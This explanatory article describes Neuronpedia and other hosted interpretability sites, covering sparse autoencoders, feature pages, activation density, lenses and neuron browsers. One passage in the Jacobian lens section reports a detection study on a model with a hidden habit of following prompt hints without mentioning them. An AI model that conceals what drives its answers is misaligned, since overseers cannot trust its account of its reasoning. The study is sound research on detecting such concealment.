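# Neuronpedia and Hosted Platforms for Browsing Features and Circuits

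## What does a hosted feature browser let people look at?

A hosted interpretability platform is a website where anyone can inspect the internals of a language model without downloading the model or writing code. Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. The main platform is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023 and which the non-profit project Decode Research now runs. A visitor can open a page about one small component of a model, read a short description of what the component responds to, look at the text it is based on, and test the component on a new sentence. On most pages the component is a "feature", which a second, smaller network has extracted from the model.

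### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to work with, has 12 layers and passes a list of 768 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

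Each layer contains a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). A neuron is a single unit in that block, and it outputs one number for each token. The obvious way to study a model is therefore to take the neurons one at a time, collect the texts on which each is most active, and describe what those texts have in common.

For many neurons, the texts seem to have little in common. In the best-known case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neuronpedia's page for the first neuron of GPT-2 Small shows the same problem with text. GPT-4 Turbo described the neuron as responding to personal names or locations. GPT-5, using the same method, described it as responding to one particular basketball player and to sequences of repeated numerals.

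Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, which means that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. The course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* give the example of GPT-3, where a layer has about 12,000 dimensions but the internet contains many more than 12,000 concepts. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers in the activation, and a model can fit in far more directions than dimensions as long as only a few are in use at once. Anthropic's researchers relied on both ideas when they looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, in work they published on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

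In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who helped find one of the circuits that first suggested superposition, now blames the messy neurons of early image models on flawed architectures and weak tools. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, though the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in a related model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

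Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on an unrelated prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron adds "John" for both prompts. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

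The matter is not settled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the switching-off test on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, nobody could follow how the model handles a single token by reading that many descriptions. Neuronpedia now hosts neurons too, but most of its tools still use the older approach of replacing neurons with learned features.

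### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation for one token, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. Each dᵢ is also a list of 768 numbers. It is a fixed direction that the SAE learned in training, and it is what people mean by feature number i. The number fᵢ, which is zero or positive, is the strength of that feature on this token. The list b is a baseline that is the same for every token, and Σᵢ means adding up the terms for all the features in the dictionary. Suppose only two features are active on the token "neurons", with strengths 12 and 3. The SAE's version of the activation is then b + 12d₁ + 3d₂, and someone who knows what the two directions stand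 for can interpret the previously opaque list of 768 numbers.

The encoder is the half of the SAE that computes the strengths. In the version described in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, it multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result, and sets every negative result to zero. The other half, the decoder, is the sum above. Google PAIR explains in a plain-language guide that training reduces the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction, while penalising the SAE for using many features at once. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features, which would be no easier for a reader to interpret than neurons. Too heavy a penalty makes the reconstruction worse. In practice, the reconstruction always misses some of x, which is why the formula has ≈ and not =.

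A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse middle layer and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, rather than to reproduce its own input. Its features therefore describe steps in the model's computation, which makes transcoders the usual choice for tracing how one feature leads to another.

Joseph Bloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, which anyone can download, show how many features a browser may have to cover. There is one SAE for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, trained on 300 million tokens of web text, and each dictionary is 32 times as wide as the activation. That makes 24,576 features per SAE and about 295,000 for the whole model. This total is small by present standards but still too many for anyone to read through, so a browser needs search, and search requires a description of every feature.

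### A visit to one feature page

One feature of GPT-2 Small concerns neurons in the brain. Its Neuronpedia page has two labels, "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics". Labels like these are usually written by a language model given some of the texts on which the feature was most active. Visitors can read the labels to learn roughly what to expect, then check whether they are accurate.

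The first thing to check is the example texts, or top activations, which are passages from a sample of web text with the strength of the feature marked on each token. Comparing these passages with the feature's label often takes seconds. For example, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a running list of recent labels, includes a feature of Google's Gemma 2B whose label mentions small and medium-sized enterprises, shown beside a passage containing the words "small and medium enterprises". The comparison is harder when the passages share two or three things and the label names only one.

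The page then lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely as the model's next output, with the change in each token's logit. On the brain-neuron page, the promoted tokens are "neurons" (3.47), "neuron" (3.05) and "neuronal" (2.27), followed by "hippocamp", "cortical", "cortex" and "synaptic". These fit the labels. The suppressed tokens, which include "weather", "Carnival" and "Destruction", have no evident theme, and their logits change much less, falling by at most 0.85.

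The page also gives the activation density, which is the share of sampled tokens on which the feature is active. Here it is 0.033%, or about one token in 3,000. For SAEs of this family, Neuronpedia took its sample from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, so the feature was active on roughly a thousand tokens. Features with a low density tend to have a narrow meaning. Another brain-related feature on Neuronpedia is active on 0.485% of tokens, about fifteen times as many. Its labels describe the brain's anatomy and function in general, and it promotes "proteins", "enzymes" and "genes" as well as "neurons".

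The page also has a box for entering new text, which Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, recommends for checking theories about a feature. The visitor might enter one sentence about motor neurons and muscles and another about artificial neurons in a computer program. If the feature activates equally strongly on "neurons" in both, the phrase "in brain-related contexts" is wrong and the second label is better. The result depends partly on where in the model the SAE is applied. Before the first layer has run, an activation contains only the token and its position, so a feature found there cannot distinguish the two sentences.

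A script can run the same test on many words. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature of the model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with z. A script sent 427 such words from a Scrabble list to the site, and the feature was active on every one. This is good evidence that the feature does not miss z-words, but a second list would be needed to test whether it is also active on other words.

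### What hosting adds

A programmer can do everything in that visit without a website. *SAE Lens*, a free software library that Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain, can download SAEs, train new ones and generate feature pages. But the programmer has to load the model, run it over millions of tokens, store the activations of each of the 24,576 features, and pay for a language model to write the labels. For anything much larger than GPT-2 Small, this also requires a GPU, the expensive kind of processor that such models run on.

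"Hosted" means that someone else has done this work and keeps the results online. The example texts, statistics and labels are already in a database, and the model and the SAE run on the site's servers so that visitors can test sentences. Each feature has a permanent address made up of the model's name, the SAE's name and the feature's number, so a researcher can cite a feature in a paper and readers can open it directly. The site also saves the results of searches and steering experiments. According to Neuronpedia, a shared link can then load them at once instead of taking about ten seconds to compute them again. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the service as "no setup and no GPU". The code is also open, so anyone can run a private copy of the site.

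The main functions of these platforms are feature pages, search, steering and attribution graphs. Visitors search the feature labels to find the right page among millions. Steering lets them change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction dᵢ to the activations while the model is writing, or by suppressing that direction, and the site shows the altered output. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt that shows which features contributed to which others and to the token the model predicted. Neuronpedia has further tools, including one for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

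At the end of November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page offered search over 50 million features and other directions, and more than five terabytes of data. It listed 43 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All have openly published weights, which an outside site needs to run them. In March 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reported 11 models, over 60 million features and four terabytes of data. The newer feature count covers only what visitors can search, which probably explains the drop. The latest addition is 8.6 million neurons, with 1.3 million explanations from community researchers. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists nine models in that collection, while the documentation lists ten. The documentation also lists more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

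### Feature, evidence and label

A feature page shows three things that are easy to confuse: the feature, the evidence about it, and its label. The feature is the direction dᵢ, together with the encoder weights that determine when it is active. These numbers are stored in a file and stay the same whatever anyone writes about them. The evidence is a record of how the feature behaved, made up of example texts, the density, the promoted and suppressed tokens, and the results of live tests. It is only a sample, and a different collection of texts could produce different examples. The label is a sentence that a person or, far more often, a language model wrote after seeing part of the evidence.

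Sometimes a feature's page shows evidence that casts doubt on its label. One GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia has two labels about neurotransmitters, from two different language models, but the tokens it promotes include "mast", "vine", "riter" and "SCHOOL". The labels could still be right, because a feature can respond to one thing and promote another. The feature's density is more worrying. It rounds to 0.000%, which means the feature was active on fewer than 16 of the 3.1 million sampled tokens, so there was very little evidence to base a label on. On another page, Neuronpedia displays as the feature's explanation a reply from GPT-4 Turbo that all the activations it received were zero and that it could not tell what the neuron responds to.

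An accurate label can also leave out what matters. The Llama neuron that adds "John" had an automatic description of the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap point out that this description does not mention John, so anyone searching descriptions for that name would have missed the neuron.

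## How did these platforms develop, and which exist now?

### Browsers before Neuronpedia

Researchers published web pages about neurons before they had learned features to show. In 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, which displayed pictures of the kind of input that most strongly activates each unit in several image networks. To make such a picture, a program adjusts an image step by step to make the chosen unit more active. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes the result for a network that works on handwritten digits, where neurons in early layers respond most to lines and curves in particular positions, and neurons in late layers respond most to whole digits. Microscope used a later version of this technique, which Chris Olah published in 2017.

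A program can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word, so browsers for language models have mostly shown real text. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope gave each neuron a page with the passages on which it was most active, and left readers to work out what those passages had in common. In 2023 OpenAI gave that job to a language model. Willison reports in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that GPT-4 wrote explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and then named clusters of similar explanations. To score each explanation, OpenAI had a model use only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage, then measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

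In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers published a browser for SAE features from a very small model. They published another in May 2024 with their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many later feature pages, including Neuronpedia's, have a similar layout. But the Claude browser is a fixed record because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

### The game

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin built it with data from OpenAI and Neuroscope and informal advice from the researcher William Saunders, and within three weeks had turned it into a game. Each neuron was a puzzle with its top activations as clues, and players could vote for an existing explanation or write a new one. The first "campaign" covered layer 6 of the model. Later versions added pixel art, levels, a shop selling hats, and a second mode in which players checked each other's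 explanations.

The game scored each new explanation with OpenAI's method, which cost about $0.24 each time. Lin paid for this personally at first, and so limited players to three new explanations a day, later raised to ten. The long-term aim was to train a model on the best human explanations to explain neurons more accurately than GPT-4 did.

By the public release, players had written more than 3,000 explanations, over half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin later put the total at more than 10,000, with half beating GPT-4. This is weaker evidence for human explainers than it appears, because players who liked GPT-4's explanation could vote for it, so they probably wrote their own mostly where GPT-4 had done badly. The scoring method also tended to ignore context, so a player could outscore GPT-4 with a less accurate explanation. For example, if a neuron was active on "cat" only after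 the name of a colour, the explanation "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than one that mentioned the colour.

The neurons were another difficulty. Early players reported that some neurons responded to two separate patterns that nobody could connect. One of the risks Lin had listed for the project was that neurons might be the wrong unit to study. Other researchers had already begun extracting features with SAEs, and three of them, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart, supplied features for the game. Only about 3,000 of these features were ever active, and about 800 of those were only weakly active.

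Lin closed the game in early 2024, explaining that it served one part of one research question, while the same site could serve many researchers with different questions. Automated descriptions have since become cheaper, which also weakens the case for crowdsourcing. In 2024 the research lab Transluce had language models describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. These descriptions averaged 0.61 on Transluce's automated measure, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones.

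### From game to research service

Under Joseph Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia shifted its focus to SAE features and made researchers its main users. The first large collection was Bloom's own set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Because top activations can mislead, researchers could test features on their own sentences from the start of this phase. In March 2024, Neuronpedia opened what it calls the first interpretability API, which lets other programs request the same data and tests.

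Most of the site's growth came from working with one research group at a time. When a group brought a new method, Neuronpedia built pages for it and made the new functions available to everyone. For example, AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, added search for "concepts" that did not come from an SAE. But a very small team had to write and check the code for every collaboration. In early 2025 Lin paused most other changes for two months to prepare the code for release, partly so that outside researchers could do more of this work themselves.

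The open-source release of March 2025 let research groups load their own features into a private copy of the site, or keep the web pages and replace the server that runs the model. Neuronpedia also published its data, including more than 50 million explanations and three billion activation records. Lin described a prototype "safety dashboard" for testing a model's weak points, made with only small changes to the steering page.

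In June 2025 Neuronpedia added attribution graphs in its first collaboration with Anthropic, and in August it announced joint work on circuits with several other organisations. In November, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* introduced the site's biggest model at the time, using an SAE that Goodfire had trained. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced the release of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which covers ten Gemma 3 models with more than 64 million features, more than the whole site had held ten months earlier. Neuronpedia was still uploading the feature pages and labels at the time of the announcement, and expected to finish in mid-February.

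In April 2026 Neuronpedia added OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, small models in which most of the connection weights are zero. They did not fit the site's existing pages because a neuron's negative activations carry meaning as well as its positive ones. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on the Python keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted". Neuronpedia therefore built a page that shows the two sets of examples side by side and labels each separately. Its usual labelling methods kept producing vague labels like "snippets of code", because all the text was Python. A new method written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

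Many of the 2026 additions were tools that do not depend on a dictionary of features. In May, the site added natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into sentences.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Neuronpedia launched the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed. The lens lists words that a model may have "in mind" at a given token and layer. Neuronpedia demonstrates it by asking Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. Partway through its layers, the top word in the lens is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

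An older method, the logit lens, takes the activation h from a middle layer and treats it as if it had come from the last one:

logit lens: scores = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token. The weakness is that middle layers may represent "spider" in a different direction from the last layer. The Jacobian lens adds a correction:

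Jacobian lens: scores = W · norm(J h)

The matrix J describes how a small change in h would change the model's final activations on average, at this token and at later ones. Anthropic averaged it over about 1,000 prompts. If J leaves h unchanged, the two lenses are the same. Later tokens matter because models often retrieve information before they need it. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" several words before "basketball" is a likely next word.

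The lens can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "twenty-two" in some models, has no entry. Visitors can also swap one concept for another and see whether the model's answer changes. Neuronpedia found that it was easy to make the swap too strong on smaller models, and had to apply it to fewer layers. By 10 July it offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B.

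Outside tests have given mixed results. A team that received an advance draft from Anthropic reproduced several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The team also found that on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of prose that turns out to be verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at recognising what kind of text it was given. The team considered the lens about as useful as SAEs and said it took fewer resources to make. They found it good for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less good for confirming them.

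Another researcher tested the lens that Neuronpedia had released for Qwen2.5-7B on a model with a known hidden habit of following hints in its prompts without mentioning them. A detector using the lens scored 0.746 on new examples. A simple count of the words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the researcher had set in advance. On control examples with no hidden habit, the detector scored 0.591. The researcher counted this as chance, although the uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659 was entirely above 0.5. So far, nobody has shown in this setting that the lens detects more than a reader of the transcript could.

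The Jacobian lens failed most clearly on GPT-2. An independent tester fitted new lenses to GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium and checked how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium model, and about the same at the remaining layer. In the small model's early layers, it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, which is closer to what it was designed for.

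The tester first used 30 text sequences, but repeating the test with 150 made little difference, and Anthropic had found ten prompts almost as good as a thousand. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the result. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case, since earlier research found that the logit lens works unusually well on it. The test also included no questions with a hidden intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The result is a good reason to distrust the lens on small, old models, but it is weak evidence about the much larger models for which Neuronpedia mainly offers it.

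Neuronpedia added an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. There are now enough variants that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*. The guide also recommends a benchmark, WorkspaceBench, for understanding what such a lens should be able to do.

### HeadVis

Neuronpedia released HeadVis in June 2026 with Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic. It lets visitors browse attention heads, and the site now has 36,000 of them. Heads need a different kind of display from features. A feature has one strength per token, while a head gives a weight to each pair of tokens, which determines how much information the later token takes from the earlier one. To understand a head, a reader has to know which words it connects and what it copies between them. SAEs and transcoders for single layers do not show this, so adding more feature pages would not have provided it.

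### The return to neurons

In November 2026 Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons, in a post called *"Neuron"pedia and ICA Lens*. The 1.3 million community explanations cover at most about 15% of the 8.6 million neurons in the new collection, so a visitor who opens a neuron at random will usually find example texts but no community explanation.

The research behind this change had been developing all year. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that a similarly small number of them can account for what a model does. They then built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. This matters for a hosted site because neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary first, and using them avoids the reconstruction error that SAEs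 introduce.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire went further and tried to solve the problem that the game's players had worked on in 2023. They used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

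The other November addition, ICA Lens, also avoids training a dictionary. Independent component analysis (ICA) is an old statistical method for separating mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. Applied to a model's activations, it looks for directions whose strengths vary as independently as possible. *ICA Lens* (2026) reports that the method is faster than training an SAE and competitive with SAEs on probing tasks, which test whether a simple classifier can read a given property from the directions. Liu and Han's released version (*ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, 2026) needed one million tokens of text, compared with 300 million for each of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs.

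Standard ICA finds at most as many directions as there are numbers in the activation, so there are far fewer pages to label than with an SAE. But if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, ICA must leave some out or combine them. Its scores can also be negative, so each direction has a positive and a negative end to explain. Component numbers are specific to one layer and one fitted version, so component 50 in one release is unrelated to component 50 in another. Liu and Han's lab, the Effective, Efficient, and Explainable AI Lab, runs its own browser for these directions, ICAExplorer.

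### Other hosted browsers

Most other browsers cover one model or accompany one piece of research. In Transluce's Monitor, which uses the neuron descriptions mentioned above, a visitor chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sees which described neurons were active during a reply, and can strengthen or suppress them. Monitor suits someone who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer but has no particular feature in mind, whereas Neuronpedia's feature pages start from a component. Goodfire published maps of Llama 3 features in 2024, with related features placed near each other, and now has an atlas of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied.

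*Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* (Nguyễn, 2024) presents a simpler web page, much like Neuroscope, for looking up the texts that strongly activate each neuron. The code is open so that others can make the same kind of collection for another model. InterPLM, by Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford, applies SAEs to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Its users can compare features with what biologists already know about a protein, such as where it binds to other molecules. Researchers rarely have such an independent record for checking feature labels in text models.

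The *Neuron Persona Library* and a follow-up to it show the effects of intervening on a neuron, but not the texts that normally activate it. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered that it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

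These replies are poor evidence of what the neurons normally do. The first push was 1.25 times the typical size of the layer's whole activation, and the program reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. The library also uses only one question, and Claude Haiku wrote all the labels without any human check. The results are fairly stable, though. When the makers reran 580 clear personas in three different batch arrangements, 536 reappeared.

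Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* applies the same idea to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. This library covers a sample of the neurons, with more from the later layers, so its figures do not measure how common such replies are across the whole model. It also includes pairs of neurons pushed at the same time. OpenAI's Codex picked 42 of the newer results for being surprising, specific and readable, so they are good for browsing but not representative.

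Neuronpedia's main advantage over these sites is that it is still being developed, with eight update posts published between January and November 2026. It also keeps features from many research groups in one place and in one format.

| Platform | Opened | What visitors can inspect | Models | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | Features, neurons, attention heads, steering, attribution graphs, lenses | 43 open-weight models | Code and data |
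| Nguyễn's neuron browser | June 2024 | Texts that strongly activate each neuron | Llama-3-8B | Code and data |
| Transluce's Monitor | October 2024 | Described neurons active in a chat, with steering | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code and descriptions |
| InterPLM | 2024 | SAE features of proteins | ESM-2 | Code |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | November 2026 | Individual neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Public web access |
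| *Neuron Persona Library* | 2026 | Replies after pushing one neuron | Qwen3-8B | Downloadable results |
| Breen's Talkie library | 2026 | Replies after pushing one or two neurons | Talkie | Downloadable results |

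## How is a feature page built, and what does each part show?

Neuronpedia creates the stored parts of a feature page once, by running a model over a fixed collection of text. The page's contents therefore depend on earlier choices, mainly about the amount and kind of text to use.

### From text to stored page

*SAEDashboard*, a program published by Decode Research, generates the pages. It extends an earlier library that Callum McDougall announced in *SAE-VIS* as a way to make pages like Anthropic's.

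Building a feature page starts with a corpus of text. In its instructions, Neuronpedia usually recommends the model's own training data. The program samples passages, which the site calls prompts, from the corpus and runs the model on them up to the layer that the SAE covers. The SAE's encoder then computes the strength of each feature on each token.

For one of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, calculating the strength of 24,576 features on each of 3.1 million tokens gives about 77 billion numbers, nearly all zero. The program handles 128 features at a time to keep the data manageable. For each feature, it counts the tokens on which the strength is above zero to get the density, and groups the strengths into a histogram. It keeps the passages with the highest strengths and, following Anthropic's layout, a sample of passages from lower ranges. It calculates the promoted and suppressed tokens from the feature's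 direction, without using any text.

A conversion script then puts the results into Neuronpedia's format, and the site loads them into its database. Generating the data for one SAE takes between half an hour and a few hours, depending on the hardware and model size. A language model writes the labels afterwards. Outside researchers can do most of this themselves, but they have to contact Neuronpedia to upload the files.

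### Density and the size of the sample

The size of the sample varies a great deal between pages. A Neuronpedia page for a feature of Gemma 3 27B lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens. A Neuronpedia page for Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million. Suppose that a feature in each model is active on one token in a million:

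| | Gemma 3 page | Llama Scope page |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sample | 122 million | 3.1 million |
| Expected number of active tokens | 122 | 3 |
| Chance that the feature is never active | Practically zero | About 4% |
| True rates consistent with that number (95% range) | 0.8 to 1.2 per million | 0.2 to 2.8 per million |
| Density shown on the page | 0.000% | 0.000% |

The chances and ranges in the table assume that activations are independent. In real text, activations cluster, because a document that mentions a rare subject once tends to mention it again. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows. For example, all three active tokens in the Llama sample could come from the same sentence.

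With 122 active tokens, a reader can tell roughly how common the feature is in this kind of text, and the sample probably includes most of what the feature regularly responds to. If a tenth of its activations concerned a second, unrelated subject, a sample of 3 would miss that subject 73% of the time, while a sample of 122 would almost never miss it. But the page displays only some of the passages, so the second subject could be in the sample and not be shown. With 3 active tokens, a reader can safely conclude only that the feature exists, is rare, and responded to those passages.

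A reader can't tell these cases apart from the density panel, because one token in a million is 0.0001%, which rounds to zero on both pages. On a sample of 122 million tokens, a density of 0.000% can mean anything from no active tokens to about 600. A layer-40 feature of Gemma 3 27B on Neuronpedia has this density. To interpret a density, a reader has to check the number of prompts, which the page lists under its configuration details. The Llama Scope feature mentioned above has a density of 0.086% and the earlier Gemma feature has only 0.005%, yet the Gemma page draws on about 6,000 active tokens and the Llama page on about 2,700.

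Passage length also limits what a feature page can show. The Llama Scope SAEs were trained with a context of 1,024 tokens, but their pages use passages of 128 tokens. If a feature activates only when a text returns to something mentioned 300 tokens earlier, these pages cannot show that activation.

Researchers also use density to judge whether a feature is worth studying. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) counts a feature as "almost dead" if it is active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which is about 31 tokens in the Llama sample. A feature that is active on a large share of tokens may look like noise, since its passages have little in common. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found evidence that such features can reflect real functions that the model performs on many tokens. High density is therefore a reason to doubt a narrow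 label, but it does not show that the feature is useless.

### Why the choice of text matters

The Gemma and Llama samples also contain different kinds of text. The Gemma page uses lmsys and oasst1, two collections of conversations with AI assistants, and the Llama page uses SlimPajama, which is mostly web text. A feature that responds to the way an assistant opens its replies might be common in the Gemma sample and almost absent from the Llama sample. Densities from the two pages are therefore not directly comparable, even after adjusting for sample size. One Neuronpedia page lists its corpus only as "Various", so the reader can't tell what kinds of text the feature was tested on.

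For some chat models, Neuronpedia now shows two sets of top activations, one from chats and one from other text. On its pages for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, readers can also switch between formatted conversations and the raw tokens. The raw view includes the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, which the formatted view hides, so readers can see when a feature responds to one of them.

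The corpus caused the most trouble with OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained only on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Neuronpedia generated the first pages from ordinary collections of Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the comments, variable names and pieces of text in these collections contained words the models had not seen in training, so the top activations were impossible to interpret. Neuronpedia then removed or replaced the unfamiliar words in an existing Python dataset and generated the pages again, which made the passages easier to understand.

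The change makes sense because a model's reaction to words it never learned reveals little about how it handles normal code. But the pages therefore describe the model's behaviour on a cleaned-up kind of Python. Lin and colleagues report no measurements of the improvement and warn that the release has not been fully validated. Some of the remaining confusion may also come from the model itself. Gao and colleagues found that, even on the original training data, only some of the components they studied responded to exactly one thing.

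An SAE feature's activation is never negative, so its page needs only one list of top activations. Units in a weight-sparse model can also have negative activations, so their pages have a second list for those.

Gao and colleagues give an example from a model that closes quoted strings in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark they began with. In the first layer, unit 985 is positive on both kinds of opening mark, while unit 460 is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses unit 985 to find the opening mark and copies unit 460's value from there to the end of the string. A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one. If a page showed only unit 460's highest values, readers would take it for a detector of double quotation marks and miss that its negative values indicate single ones.

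### Strong and weak activations

Even with a suitable corpus, the strongest passages can give the wrong impression of a feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described an early case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, and to historical events or sentences that begin with a date in one set of Wikipedia sentences. In novels, its top sentences were about people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

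Across the four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also ran the same test on random directions, which had no expected meaning. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. A clear theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction for that theme. The researchers attribute these patterns to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences for any direction tend to resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences differ from one corpus to the next.

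Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora rather than strong and weak activations, but the two problems are related. For a given neuron and pair of corpora, the ranges of activation strength for the top ten sentences overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. In those cases, a page that combined the two corpora would show only the first corpus's pattern at the top, and the second's would appear only among weaker activations.

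The study covered a small number of neurons and one activation per sentence. SAEs are partly meant to find directions with a more consistent meaning, and they reduce the problem but do not remove it. One feature in Anthropic's 2023 browser responds to Arabic script. When its strength is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Overall, about one in five of the tokens that activate it is not Arabic, which a reader who saw only the top passages would not suspect. Still, Arabic makes up just 0.13% of the training text, so even the weakest activations fall on Arabic far more often than chance would predict.

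Weak activations usually matter less to the model's output, so it is reasonable to look at the strongest ones first. Raising a token's logit by 1.1 makes it about three times as likely relative to the other tokens. If a feature has that effect at a strength of 1, then at a strength of 5 it makes the token about 243 times as likely. This applies mainly to features near the end of the model, where few later layers can change the result. A feature in an early layer may pass on information that matters even when it activates weakly.

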